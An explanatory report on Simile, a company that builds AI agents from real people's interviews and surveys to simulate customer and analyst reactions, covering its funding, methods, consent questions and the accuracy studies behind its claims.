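# Simile's commercial uses: predicting what customers will buy and what analysts will ask

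## What is Simile, and what did it say its simulations would be used for?

Simile is an American software company that sells simulations of people. It collects interviews and survey answers from real people, called participants, and uses each participant's answers to build an agent, an AI model set up to answer new questions the way that participant would. To learn how its customers might react to a new product or message, a business can question thousands of agents instead. Simile and one of its main customers, the pharmacy chain and health insurer CVS Health, also call the agents "agentic twins".

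Joon Sung Park, Michael Bernstein, Percy Liang and Lainie Yallen founded Simile in 2025, according to Preqin's *Simile AI, Inc*, an entry in a database of private investments. It is based in Palo Alto, California. At first it worked without publicity. On an early version of its website, Simile said it was in stealth mode and shared little more than its belief that simulations would change how people make decisions. It launched publicly in the second week of February 2026, with news of $100 million in funding.

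Three of the founders come from Stanford University. Park, the chief executive, started the company while finishing his doctorate in computer science there, according to The Star's *To know what your customers think, just ask their AI twins*, a reprint of a New York Times article from July 2026. Bernstein and Liang are computer science professors at Stanford who advised Park's research. Bernstein co-wrote a paper on ImageNet, the collection of labeled pictures behind much of modern computer vision. Liang was the lead researcher on the 2021 paper that coined the term "foundation model", meaning a large AI model that developers can adapt to many tasks. Yallen had worked on bringing products to market at the AI startups Hebbia and Valence.

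### From a simulated town to a company

The idea goes back to *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023), an experiment that Park ran with Bernstein, Liang and three other researchers. They built a small town called Smallville inside a computer game resembling The Sims and populated it with 25 characters. They wrote a paragraph about each character, covering such things as job and relationships, and used the language model behind ChatGPT to choose what the character did next. The model could not process a character's whole history at once, so the software logged what each character had seen and done and gave the model only the entries that scored highest for recency, importance and relevance to the moment. The model also drew broader conclusions about the character's life from the log, and it wrote a plan for each day. The researchers gave one character, a café owner named Isabella,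 the wish to hold a Valentine's Day party, and then ran the town for two simulated days. By the end, 13 of the 25 characters, including Isabella, knew about the party, and five of the twelve guests had turned up. When the researchers interviewed the seven who stayed away, three mentioned other commitments, while four expressed interest but had never planned to go.

Nobody in Smallville was a copy of a real person, so the experiment could not show whether such characters predict what real people do. The researchers measured believability instead. They asked 100 people to rank answers from the full system, from versions with parts of the memory switched off, and from paid workers who wrote in character. The full system ranked highest, ahead of the human writers. The researchers also reported that the characters were too polite and cooperative. Isabella, for example, received many unsuitable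 suggestions for her party and rarely said no. That would be a serious fault in a simulated customer, because a company testing a product idea needs to hear when people dislike it.

In that paper, Park and colleagues warned researchers and designers against using generative agents to replace the people they would otherwise consult. They recommended the technique for early prototypes, when participants are hard to gather, and for tests that would be difficult or risky to run on people. Simile's business is in tension with that advice, although its agents, unlike the residents of Smallville, are based on data about real participants.

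In *Simulating Humans at Scale*, a June 2026 podcast interview with Sequoia Capital, Park described how the research led to a company. A year before Smallville, his team had simulated the members of an online forum so that a designer could see how people might behave under a given set of rules before opening the forum. After Smallville, social scientists asked to run their experiments on the system. Executives and board members of large companies, some of whom had seen the demonstration on visits to Stanford, then asked whether they could do the same with their surveys and market experiments. Park's team later built agents modeled on about 1,000 real Americans to check whether such simulations were accurate, and he, Bernstein and Liang began to discuss starting a company.

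### The two funding rounds

Simile has announced two rounds of venture capital, in which investors buy shares in a young private company. Index Ventures led the first, a $100 million Series A, in February 2026. In its launch post, Simile's *The Simulation Company*, the company also listed the investment firms Hanabi, A\* and Bain Capital Ventures. Several well-known individuals put in money too:

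- Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI
- Fei-Fei Li, the computer scientist who led the ImageNet project
- Adam D'Angelo, a co-founder of the question-and-answer site Quora
- Guillermo Rauch, founder of the web software company Vercel
- Scott Belsky, a co-founder of Behance, a site where designers show their work.

Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that represented Simile, confirmed a week later that the round had closed.

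The second round, led by the investment firm Greenoaks, followed on July 30, 2026, and raised $200 million at a valuation of $2 billion. The Star named Index Ventures, Hanabi, A\*, Bain Capital Ventures, CVS Health Ventures and Definition as the other investors, and Daily Research News, a trade publication for market researchers, added Factory. CVS Health is therefore both a customer and, through its venture arm, a part-owner, which may bias its executives' praise for the product. Both publications counted CVS Health Ventures among the existing investors, so its stake predates July, although Simile's February list, which ended with "and others", did not name it.

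Shardul Shah, a partner at Simile's investor Index Ventures, recalled Park's ambition "to simulate the entire planet" in *Life, the Universe, and Simile*. He wrote that he had not seen such demand from large companies since the early days of Wiz, a cloud security firm. By July, Simile's goal was to simulate all 8 billion people on Earth, according to PYMNTS's *Simile Raises $200 Million for AI Digital Twin Service*. The article also reported a nearer-term aim for the new funding, a "confidence model" that would predict how accurate each simulation is. This would be useful to buyers because a simulation returns an answer whether or not the answer is right.

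### What companies pay market researchers for

Simile is selling into market research, an old trade. Before launching a product, a company often asks potential customers what they think and changes the product accordingly. Market research firms charge a fee to find suitable people, question them and analyze the answers. Many maintain a panel, a group of people whom a company can question repeatedly. Because the firm already knows each member's age, income and habits, a client can ask for a narrow group, such as women over 60 who take a daily prescription.

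A concept test is one of the most common jobs in market research. Researchers show people a product idea or an advertising message and record how they react, before the client spends money making or launching it. A drinks company might show each of three label designs to a few hundred people and ask how likely they would be to buy the bottle. A focus group serves a similar purpose, but a moderator leads a smaller group through a discussion, and the client listens for people's reasons as well as their opinions.

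Companies pay for research because mistakes are cheaper to fix before a launch than after it. But research costs more when the right people are hard to reach. SiliconANGLE's *AI digital twin startup Simile raises $100M in funding* (2026) gave the example of a new software firm that wants feedback from executives at Fortune 500 companies. Park told Sequoia Capital that his customers often complain about access to the right population, and that they usually test five to ten ideas at most. He pitches Simile as a way to test 1,000 ideas on 1,000 different groups at once.

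Sonya Huang, who interviewed Park, objected that a company could run 1,000 real advertisements on Facebook and count the clicks, and that real behavior should be more valuable than simulated behavior. Park replied that a simulation can cover more people than Facebook reaches, and that the people who respond to online experiments are not representative of everyone else. Both points have some merit, but they concern who gets asked. An agent's answer is still a prediction that somebody has to check, whereas a click records what a real person did. Ordinary surveys have a related weakness that researchers call the say-do gap, the difference between what people say they will do and what they do. Park acknowledged the gap and said that Simile collects data on behavior to close it.

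In July, Simile made a newer argument for testing ideas in advance. It said that AI has made it easy to produce a product or a campaign, so the harder problem is deciding what to produce and for whom. This is a sales argument, but a plausible one, since a marketing team that can generate 200 slogans in an afternoon cannot test them all on a human panel. It doesn't show that agents can do the sorting, and The Next Web's *To find out what customers think* (2026) described that premise as contested because critics doubt that AI stand-ins capture how people behave.

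A company whose shares trade on a stock exchange reports its results every quarter and usually holds an earnings call the same day. While investors listen, executives present the figures and then take questions from analysts, who study the company for banks and investment firms and advise on whether to buy its shares. A poor answer about falling margins or a delayed product can move the share price within minutes, so staff help executives prepare by listing likely questions. A company that knew the questions in advance could have the relevant figures ready or address a worry in its opening remarks.

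### The uses named in February 2026

Simile's launch post named three uses for its simulations, none of which was predicting purchases. Bloomberg News reported that use on February 12, and PYMNTS summarized the report the same week in *Simile Raises $100 Million for AI That Aims to Predict Human Behavior*. Simile's home page advertised other uses, most of them close to ordinary market research.

| Use | Who named it | Status given at the time |
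|---|---|---|
| Predicting which products customers will buy | Bloomberg, via PYMNTS | A purpose of the tools that the funding would help develop |
| Predicting which questions analysts will ask | Bloomberg, via PYMNTS | A purpose of the same tools |
| Deciding what to stock and display | Simile, in Bloomberg's report, via PYMNTS | CVS was testing it |
| Rehearsing earnings calls | Simile's launch post | In use at "leading companies" |
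| Modeling litigation outcomes | Simile's launch post | In use at "leading companies" |
| Testing policy changes | Simile's launch post | In use at "leading companies" |
| Testing changes to a user interface | SiliconANGLE | A task the model promised to make easier |
| Testing concepts, studying customer segments, reaching niche groups | Simile's home page | Features of the product on sale |

The trial at CVS was the only specific use for which Simile named the customer. It did not identify the companies that use its software to rehearse earnings calls, model lawsuits or test policies. It also did not explain "policy changes", which could mean a shop's rules on returns or a government's rules on benefits. Six customers, including CVS, endorsed Simile on its home page. They wrote about understanding customers and developing products, and none mentioned an earnings call or a lawsuit.

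The table lists two uses for earnings calls: predicting analysts' questions and rehearsing the call. Anyone with a transcript of the real call can score the predictions. A rehearsal is harder to score, because executives may come away better prepared even if the simulated questions differ from the real ones. Forecasts of purchases can also be checked, since sales figures eventually show whether they were right. Forecasts of how lawsuits will end can be checked against verdicts, but these are fewer and take longer to arrive, and many cases settle first.

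Later accounts focused mostly on market research. Park told Sequoia Capital in June that customers usually begin with concrete problems, and he gave concept testing as a big, straightforward example. He said some customers "very routinely" ask for a simulation of their earnings call, which surprised him at first. He described it as a multi-agent simulation, in which agents react to one another as well as to the client's question. In July, The Star described the service as a way to test reactions to new products and learn how consumers see a brand. Park then planned to expand beyond survey-based research into what he called dynamic simulations, which would follow agents over time, for example as they try a product for a week.

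## How does a real person's interview become an agent that a company can question?

A client starts a project with Simile by naming the people it wants to understand, much as it would with a market research firm. A company that sells packaged goods across the United States might want the general population, while a company entering a new market might want people in their 20s and 30s living in California. Park gave both examples in Latent Space's August 2026 podcast interview, *Simulation*.

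Simile then finds real people who fit the description. It recruits them through vendors that run human panels, including the polling company Gallup, asks for their consent and offers them an incentive. Park told Latent Space that Simile collects data from tens of thousands of people every week, and that its panel partners can reach tens of millions worldwide. Those tens of millions are people recruiters could contact, not people who already have an agent.

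### The interview and the surveys

The founders' research gives the clearest account of what a participant does. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI voice interviewer that talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The study preceded the company, and the researchers revised it in 2026 with newer models. The interviewer used a question list from the American Voices Project, a sociological study of life in the United States, and made up follow-up questions as it went. It asked participants to tell the story of their lives, and later asked whether they or anyone close to them had been arrested. The average transcript was 6,491 words long. Participants also filled in surveys, took a personality test and played games for money. They were paid $60 for the interview and the first round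 of tests.

A reporter who took a similar interview described it in Scientific American's *I Gave My Personality to an AI Agent. Here’s What Happened Next*. The interviewer, a small cartoon figure with a friendly but mechanical voice, was named Isabella, like the café owner in Smallville. It asked about topics such as vaccines, policing and coping with emotions.

Few people will give a company two hours for an interview. Park told Sequoia Capital to imagine having 15 minutes with each participant and finding the best questions to ask in that time. Simile is training its own interviewer through reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for learning as much as possible about a person in as little time as possible. Simile still asks for life stories, because Park thinks they help connect what people say with what they do. For facts and simple preferences, it uses ordinary surveys, which people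 can finish quickly.

Some evidence suggests that a shorter interview can work. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each transcript, the agents' accuracy on a social survey fell by only about two percentage points. But the remaining fifth drew on every part of a two-hour conversation, so the test can't show what a participant would reveal in a real 15-minute interview.

### Two ways to turn a record into an agent

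A language model responds to the text it is given, called the prompt, so the simplest way to build an agent is to put a participant's record in the prompt. In the study, each time the researchers asked an agent a question, their software gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 the participant's transcript, survey answers or both, and instructed it to imitate that person. All the agents used the same model and differed only in the text it received, so adding a participant didn't require training the model.

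The harder part is answering a question that the interviewer never asked. Park and colleagues identified two ways the model did this. Sometimes it used information from the participant's reply to a different question. At other times it combined the transcript with general knowledge. For example, if a participant mentioned being enrolled in school, the model could infer that this person probably had no job, and so no supervisor at work.

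Park thinks general models often have the wrong general knowledge for simulating people. They learn mostly from the web, which records what people say more than what they do, and their developers train them to reason well rather than to make human mistakes. He gave Latent Space an example from his time at Stanford, when he lived about 40 minutes' walk from campus. A model asked how to get home would probably suggest a car or a bus, but he liked to walk because it helped him think. An agent of Park would take the bus unless his record included this habit.

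The other way is to train a model on many people's behavior. Training changes the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, so the lessons apply to every agent that runs on it. Park and Bernstein took this route with two Stanford colleagues. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, gathered 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 published social science experiments. Each training example contained four things:

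- the participant's demographic profile, *P*
- the version of the experiment that the participant saw, *c*
- the question, *o*
- the participant's answer, *r*.

In one example, a conservative, high-earning woman of 42 reads a headline about Americans' insecure economic future and rates her worry about the economy from 1 to 7. In the basic version of the training, the software adjusted the model to reduce this quantity, averaged over all the examples:

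loss = −log *p*(*r* | *P*, *c*, *o*)

Here *p* is the probability the model assigned to the participant's actual answer. The loss falls as that probability rises, so the model gradually learns which answers different kinds of people tend to give in different situations.

Training helped more when the new question resembled the training data. On experiments absent from that data, training brought the model's spread of answers 26% closer to the human spread. When the data included other versions of the same experiment, the improvement was 71%. A company with a long history of similar concept tests can therefore expect more from training than one launching something unlike anything in the data.

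The trained model was also given only participants' demographics, so it could not distinguish between two women with the same profile. This made it a better-trained demographic simulation rather than a set of copies of individuals. The two methods work best together. Park and colleagues combined them using Qwen3.5-27B, a model that anyone can download and modify. With participants' interviews and surveys in the prompt, it matched 69.0% of their survey answers before training and 75.2% afterwards, while a version trained on demographics alone reached only 62.2%. The training data included other participants' answers to the same questions, which a company with a new product would not have.

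Other researchers have also trained models on behavior. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* introduces a model named Centaur and reports that it predicted new participants' behavior better than existing cognitive models and could handle unfamiliar kinds of tasks.

### What Simile has disclosed about its own model

In February 2026, Simile wrote on its home page that it was building a foundation model to predict human behavior "in any situation". In August, Park told Latent Space that Simile post-trains its own model, which means giving an existing model further training. He did not name that existing model, and he gave no figure when the hosts asked about size. Simile always trains two versions, one to predict how a population will respond and one to predict how an individual will. Both take a description of the people or person, plus whatever the client wants to show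 them. Park also said that performance had begun to improve predictably as Simile added data and computing power, but he gave no numbers.

Simile's training data consist of interviews, observations such as purchase records, and randomized controlled trials. In these trials, researchers randomly assign people to different versions of a situation so that they can attribute differences in behavior to the version. Park values the trials most because a client who hears that sales will fall wants to know what would prevent it. He told Sequoia Capital that Simile has a "huge" collection of trials from social science and pricing research and wants a model that can predict the result of any such trial.

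Simile also runs its own trials. In one type of study that Park described, participants shop in an online store and receive whatever they buy, so they have a reason to choose as they would in real life. Forecasting purchases requires this kind of evidence. Park did not say in either interview how many trials the collection holds, or how many involved people spending real money.

Simile also uses other labs' models to coordinate studies because, according to Park, the most capable general models are very good at planning research. It develops its own model to represent the views of particular groups. A client may therefore be relying on another company's model to design a study and on Simile's to supply the answers.

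CVS Health wrote in its 2026 white paper, *The Flight Simulator for Management*, that its simulations are based on 2.9 million consented responses from more than 400,000 participants across more than 200 "behavioral scenarios". Those totals match the academic dataset that Kolluri and colleagues assembled, and CVS did not explain the match. If the data are the same, the participants took part in university experiments and consented to academic research, and were not interviewed as CVS customers. Park said that Simile does not sell the model from the academic study, but its commercial models could still have been trained on the same responses.

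### Asking the agents a question

Clients reach the agents through a web product. They enter a filter that describes the people they want to hear from. They also enter what Park calls an environment, which can be a survey, an experiment or a comparison of two designs. At CVS the product works as a chat. Srikant Narasimhan, who leads customer experience and insights there, told Becker's Health IT podcast in April 2026 that results take 15 to 30 minutes. He also warned that a poorly worded question can "lead the witness", so for now only his trained researchers question the agents.

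Bain Capital Ventures, an investor, writes in *The Human Layer of AI* that clients see the range of likely responses, the reasoning behind them and a measure of confidence. The reasoning deserves caution because a model wrote it to go with a predicted answer, and the participant never gave that explanation. CVS Health reports confidence on a scale from 0 to 100%, using the model's own probabilities and its record in back-tests, which check whether a simulation reproduces known results.

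Simile can use one participant's record many times because the agent remains available after the first study. Park justifies this by saying that traits such as tolerance for risk hardly change, although he accepts that other facts, such as how often someone visited CVS last week, go out of date. CVS tries to keep its agents current by feeding them the news. Narasimhan said that agents of Democrats are given news from Democratic news organizations and agents of Republicans are given news from Republican ones. This fills a gap in the record with a guess based on party, which will be wrong for anyone who reads both or neither.

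### How wrong can a good result be?

To judge a simulated survey, Simile compares the agents' answers with those of real people. Park told Sequoia Capital that it uses "total variance distance", by which he meant total variation distance. To calculate it, take the difference between the two shares for each possible answer, ignore the minus signs, add the differences up and halve the total:

TVD = ½ × Σ |human share − agent share|

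Zero means the two sets of shares are identical, and 1 means they do not overlap at all. Park said a distance below 0.15 is "quite strong evidence" for making decisions. He presented this as a target and did not say how often Simile meets it.

Suppose a drinks company asks how likely people are to buy a new bottled tea called Concept A. The numbers below are invented.

| Answer | Real people | Agents | Difference in percentage points |
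|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely would buy | 15% | 10% | 5 |
| Probably would buy | 30% | 20% | 10 |
| Might or might not buy | 30% | 35% | 5 |
| Probably would not buy | 15% | 22% | 7 |
| Definitely would not buy | 10% | 13% | 3 |

The differences add up to 30 points, and half of that is 15, so the distance is 0.15. Market researchers often estimate the share of likely buyers by adding the top two answers, which gives 45% for real people but 30% for the agents. A result just inside Park's threshold could be almost as far off.

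Now suppose that 40% of real people are likely to buy a rival tea, Concept B, and that the agents predict this exactly. Real customers prefer A by five points, but the simulation puts B ahead by ten, so the company launches the wrong tea. If the agents had understated both concepts by 15 points, A would still have come out ahead. A client choosing between concepts therefore needs to know whether the errors run in the same direction, which a separate distance for each concept doesn't show.

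Even two groups of people would differ somewhat by chance. If the company surveyed two random samples of 200 people from the same population about Concept A, the distance between them would typically be about 0.08. With 1,000 people in each sample, it would be about 0.03, so a distance of 0.15 would be well beyond ordinary sampling error.

Total variation distance also ignores how far apart two answers are. Moving 15% of people from "definitely would buy" to "probably would buy" adds as much distance as moving them to "definitely would not buy", although the first mistake leaves the share of likely buyers unchanged. Earth mover's distance counts the steps between answers, so the first mistake scores 0.15 and the second 0.60. Park and colleagues used earth mover's distance, as did Kolluri and colleagues, so readers cannot compare either group's published figures directly with the 0.15 threshold.

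### Agents that use a product or talk to each other

In a simulated survey, each agent can answer on its own, and one agent's mistake does not affect the others. In a dynamic simulation, an agent might click through a prototype, receive a series of messages, wait between them and revise its opinion. Park told Latent Space that agents can take a web address and use the site for a while, and that the investment service Wealthfront was one of the first customers to want this kind of product testing.

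Park's favorite precedent for multi-agent simulations is a model by the economist Thomas Schelling, in which red and blue dots on a grid moved away when too many of their neighbors were the other color. Even a slight preference for same-color neighbors eventually split the grid into separate areas. Examining each dot's preference on its own would not have revealed that outcome. Similarly, what one participant says on an earnings call can change what the next one asks.

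These simulations need different checks. CVS Health proposes replaying past changes to see whether agents that act over time reproduce the known trend. For simulated conversations, it would check the mix of questions, or how often a complaint escalates, against real transcripts and logs.

Mistakes can also build up. If a simulation has five steps, each with an 85% chance of being right, and any mistake spoils the result, it will be right only 44% of the time. When Sequoia's Sonya Huang asked Park about this, he said the effect depends on the question. Some simulations converge, ending in much the same place despite small errors. His example was a social network, in which a few people always end up with far more connections than everyone else. A brand could learn from such a simulation that a few customers will dominate the conversation about it, though not necessarily which ones.

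In other simulations, the runs diverge because one small decision can change what happens next. For events such as elections and the outbreak of the First World War, Park would run the simulation perhaps 100 times and count how often each outcome occurs. He would then estimate the uncertainty in that count with bootstrap resampling, which draws repeatedly from the completed runs. If an outcome occurred in 70 of 100 runs, the method would give a range of roughly 61% to 79%.

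That range describes only how much the simulation varies from run to run. If every agent is too agreeable, as the residents of Smallville were, 100 runs may converge on the same wrong result. There is also no reliable way to tell in advance which questions the runs will converge on, which Park called an open research problem.

### Consent, customer records and manipulation

Park told Latent Space that participants know they are joining a community in which they share data and "have themselves represented in different forms". Simile wrote in February that it grounds its simulations in consent and "privacy-preserving methods". It did not describe the methods. It also did not say whether participants can later withdraw and have their agents deleted, or whether they learn which companies question their agents.

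Reusing an agent complicates consent, because a participant cannot know every question clients will ask. CVS has used agents to study why patients stop taking their medicine. Narasimhan told Becker's Health IT podcast that real patients can find the subject painful because of stigma or fear, and that the agents let his team go deeper than an interview could. The agents spare patients a difficult conversation, but they also answer for people who might have refused to discuss the subject.

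Clients can add their own records. CVS builds each agent from a short interview, behavioral signals and spending data, according to Narasimhan. He said in Fierce Healthcare's *A look at how CVS is leaning on 'agentic twins'* that the interview covers demographics, diet and lifestyle. CVS Health wrote that it also adjusts agents using past surveys, customer support contacts and the results of earlier tests, subject to consent. Park told Sequoia Capital in June that Simile and its customers were still discussing how to use such in-house data responsibly, giving CVS's 90 million customers as an example. Both accounts can be true if CVS already uses the records of people who agreed and is considering a wider program. Expanding to that scale would depend heavily on what counts as consent, since pharmacy records can reveal a person's illnesses.

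Simile acknowledges that its product could be used to manipulate people. A company could test 1,000 messages on simulated customers to find the clearest one, or the one that best exploits their fears. Simile mentioned "safeguards designed to prevent misuse" but gave no details. Park told Latent Space that Simile had not yet worked deeply in politics and wanted guardrails in place before serving that market.

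Artificial Societies, another simulation company, says more specifically in its *Privacy Policy* that its contracts forbid customers from using simulation results to target, contact or make decisions about identifiable individuals. A similar rule at Simile would protect participants from being singled out, but would not stop a client from finding the message that works best on a vulnerable group and sending it to the whole group.

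## How closely do agents match the people they copy?

The most detailed evidence comes from the founders' own study of 1,052 American adults. After a two-hour interview, participants answered surveys that included 177 multiple-choice questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey on subjects such as government spending, race relations and belief in God. They also took the personality test, played five money games and took part in five psychology experiments. Two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview, so Park and colleagues could compare each agent with its participant, and each participant with their own earlier answers.

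The study has two versions with different numbers. The 2024 version, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, used OpenAI's GPT-4o. For the revised version of late 2026, the researchers rebuilt the agents with Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger model, and tightened the scoring. By then, three authors were founders of Simile, and a fourth, the sociologist Robb Willer, held equity in the company. But the researchers had registered their main tests in advance, which left them less room to pick flattering ones, and they reported several results that don't help Simile's case.

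### Matching survey answers

The researchers counted an agent's answer as correct only if it was the exact option the participant had chosen. When an agent's record included survey answers, they removed the answer to the question they were asking. They scored 150 of the 177 questions, with these results:

| Method of prediction | Answers matched | Divided by retest agreement | Share of the gap between commonest answer and retest closed |
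|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.2% | 44% | – |
| Always picking the commonest answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Demographic simulation | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Agents with interviews | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Agents with interviews and surveys | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Fine-tuned model with interviews and surveys | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |
| Participants, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

Compared with giving everyone the most common answer, simulating people from their age, sex, race, party and ideology added about one correct answer per 100 questions, while simulating them from an interview added about ten. This is good evidence that an agent built from an interview contains information about the individual, and it is the study's strongest result for Simile's method.

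The fine-tuned model did best, but it had learned from other participants' answers to the same questions. A conventional statistical model trained on such answers, with no language model, reached 72.6%, level with the best agents that had no such training. When the researchers gave it only 200 people's answers to each question, it still reached 69.8%, about the same as the interview agents. An interview agent therefore predicted a person's answer about as well as a 200-person survey on that question would allow, provided that the company already had long survey records for everyone else. Agents could save a lot of money for a company that needs predictions about individuals on many questions, but a company that only wants to know what share of people like an idea could calculate it from the 200 answers.

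### Where the 85% comes from

The 85% in Simile's publicity comes from the 2024 version of the study. It is a normalized accuracy, meaning the agents' accuracy divided by the participants' retest agreement:

68.85% ÷ 81.25% ≈ 85%

The agents in that version therefore gave the right answer about 69% of the time. Dividing is sensible because people change their minds, misread questions and pick between neighboring options almost at random. It would be unfair to expect an agent to match someone's answers more often than that person repeats them.

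In the revised data, always picking the most common answer scores about 75% (59.3 ÷ 79.5) without using any information about the individual. An agent that scores 85% on this scale beats that rule by about ten points, although readers naturally compare 85% with zero. The last column of the table counts that rule's score as zero, and on that scale the interview agents are halfway to matching their participants as well as the participants matched themselves.

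Normalized accuracy can also exceed 100%. Suppose a person has a settled view on every yes-or-no question but ticks the wrong box 10% of the time. Their answers in two sittings would agree on 82% of the questions. An agent that knew their settled views would match either sitting on 90%, so its normalized accuracy would be 90/82, or about 110%.

The 2024 figure was also slightly too high. Some survey questions closely resembled interview questions, such as whether the participant's mother had worked for pay for at least a year while they were growing up. An agent could find those answers in the transcript without simulating anyone. Park and colleagues screened all 54,694 pairs of survey and interview questions and dropped 27 survey questions from the scoring. On the remaining 150, agents built with the older GPT-4o had a normalized accuracy of 83%. Those built with Opus 5.5 reached 88% with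 interviews and 92% with interviews and surveys. (The first of these is a point higher than in the table because the researchers calculated the ratio for each person before averaging.)

### How much of the interview is needed?

Deleting 80% of each transcript lowered the agents' accuracy by only about two points. The researchers also tried replacing the transcript with a bullet-point summary, which kept the facts but lost the participant's way of speaking, and accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 68.7%. What people said evidently mattered much more than how they said it. Shortening the transcripts hurt the older agents more, lowering their normalized accuracy from 85% to 79% in a test on 100 participants, so a better model may need less material.

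Even a full interview often doesn't cover the question an agent has to answer. The researchers used Opus 5.5 to check the transcripts of 200 participants against the 150 survey questions. On average, a transcript contained the answers to about 10% of the questions and gave a reasonable basis for inferring another 31%. Coverage was best for questions about how people see themselves (72%) and about facts and behavior (70%), and much worse for social and moral attitudes (24%). When a transcript neither contained nor clearly implied the answer, the agents still beat demographic simulation by about five points. The researchers could not fully explain this advantage.

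For a company, the subject of the interview may therefore matter more than its length. Park and colleagues warned that an interview about fashion would not be worth doing if the task was about exercise and fitness. Similarly, a life story that never mentions drinks gives an agent little information for answering a client's questions about bottled tea.

### Choices with real money

Agents built from richer records also predicted personality scores more accurately. The personality test scores five traits, such as extraversion and openness, from 1 to 5. Agents based on demographics were off by an average of 0.65 points, no better than giving everyone the average score. Agents based on interviews and surveys were off by an average of 0.47 points. Participants' own scores differed from their earlier ones by an average of 0.30 points.

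Participants knew that their choices in the games, unlike their answers in the rest of the study, could affect a bonus payment. In one game, they received $5 and decided how much to share with a stranger. In another, they could send some of $3 to a second player, who received triple the amount sent and could return any amount. In a third, four people could pay into a pot that the researchers doubled and divided equally.

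Agents built from a two-hour interview and a long survey missed participants' choices by an average of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. Predicting the sample average for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and simulating people from their demographics gave 0.27, so the interview and survey did not improve the predictions. Better predictions were possible in principle, since participants' own choices differed by only 0.21 when they chose again two weeks later.

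The agents were also less generous than the participants in two of the games. In one, they sent 52% of their money to the second player, while participants sent 68%. In the other, they put 56% into the shared pot, while participants put in 74%. The interviews and surveys did help in a fourth game, the prisoner's dilemma. Agents with both cooperated 70% of the time, close to the participants' 64%, while agents based on demographics cooperated 98% of the time.

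An agent could fail to predict how people share money with strangers and still predict what they buy. But the result should worry anyone who wants to predict purchases, because here knowing a great deal about what people say did not help to predict what they did with money. Studies of purchase intent can test whether agents do better with products.

### Effects in the right order but too large

A company testing two advertisements cares less about any one person's answer than about the difference between the groups that saw each one. The five experiments tested whether agents could predict this kind of difference. In one, some participants read that a nursing home employee had switched patients' medications on purpose, and others read that it was an accident. The researchers checked whether the first group was more interested in assigning blame. They measured each effect with Cohen's *d*,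 the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the typical spread of answers within the groups.

| Question the experiment asked | Effect among participants | Effect among agents with interviews and surveys |
|---|---|---|
| Does intent make people focus on blame? | 0.41 | 0.81 |
| Do people expect a fair procedure to soften disappointment? | 0.37 | 2.71 |
| Do people who stepped into friends' conflicts see more benefit in it? | 0.90 | 5.18 |
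| Are people readier to harm a dehumanized stranger for money? | 0.04 | −0.06 |
| Does having power make people less trusting? | 0.33 | 1.62 |

The agents showed clear effects in the same four experiments as the participants. Neither group showed an effect in the remaining experiment (fourth row), but demographic simulation wrongly produced one. Across all five experiments, the sizes of the agents' and participants' effects had a correlation of 0.92, but with so few experiments the plausible range is 0.22 to 0.99.

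These agents greatly exaggerated the sizes of the effects. The median effect among them was 4.9 times the real one, compared with 8.2 times for demographic simulation. A little over a third of the exaggeration arose because the agents' answers varied too little within each group, and the rest because the groups differed too much. A company might therefore learn from agents which advertisement works better, but their answers are a poor guide to how many more bottles the better one will sell. A company that used agents to plan a test with people could also recruit too few. To detect the effect of power on trust, researchers would need about 145 people in each group, but if they relied on the agents' result they would recruit eight.

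Fine-tuning brought the median ratio down to 1.0, but the training data included other participants' responses to the same five experiments, so this doesn't show that training would fix the exaggeration in a new experiment.

The agents were also too much alike in other ways. Their survey answers had 87% of the spread of the participants' answers, and the average correlation between pairs of survey questions was 0.21 for agents and 0.12 for people. A company using agents to divide its customers into segments could therefore find segments that look more distinct than they are. The agents were also more consistent than people. When the researchers reran the agents for 200 participants, the agents repeated 95% of their survey answers, while the participants had repeated 80% of their own. A client who gets the same result from two runs of a simulation therefore has little evidence that the result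 is right.

### An independent test with less encouraging results

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), most of them at Columbia University, tested agents on a much wider range of questions in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They used an existing panel of Americans, each of whom had spent nearly two and a half hours answering more than 500 questions about their personality, economic preferences, thinking skills and reactions to prices. The researchers put each person's answers into a prompt for GPT-4.1. They then ran 19 new studies, with 164 outcomes registered in advance, and gave the same questions to people from the panel and to their agents. In all, 1,784 people took part. The topics included luxury goods, privacy, sharing news and applying for jobs.

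They gave partial credit for near misses. On a scale from 1 to 7, an agent that answered 6 when its participant had answered 5 scored 0.833, because it was off by one step out of a possible six. They also calculated a correlation for each outcome, which shows whether participants who gave higher answers had agents that did too.

| Information given to the model | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
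|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Agents given the full record were only 0.002 more accurate than agents given 14 demographic facts, a difference small enough to be chance. The full record helped more with telling people apart, but a correlation of about 0.20 is weak. The agents' average answers were also off by about a third of a standard deviation. By the researchers' rough calculation, this made them about as reliable as the average of ten randomly chosen people's answers.

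The 0.748 here is not comparable with the 69.4% in the founders' study, though both are called accuracy, because the 0.748 gives partial credit, and random answers score 63% on that measure. *Mind the Gaps* (Dahiya, 2026), a paper from the rival simulation company Semilattice, calls this partial-credit score the field's settled measure of individual accuracy. It also notes that a model can score well on it while making everyone too similar.

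The correlation is a better guide to how useful agents are to a researcher who also surveys people. Agents' answers can make an estimate from a human survey more precise, so the researcher can survey fewer people. By a standard statistical formula, the proportional reduction is at most the square of the correlation. At 0.20, that is at most 4%, so it would take at least 960 people plus their agents to match the precision of 1,000 people alone. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement* (2026), which tested agents from the same panel, argues that an agent must predict enough of the variation between people to justify the cost of the data and modeling. The paper used results that were already known, so it could not show how agents would respond to something new.

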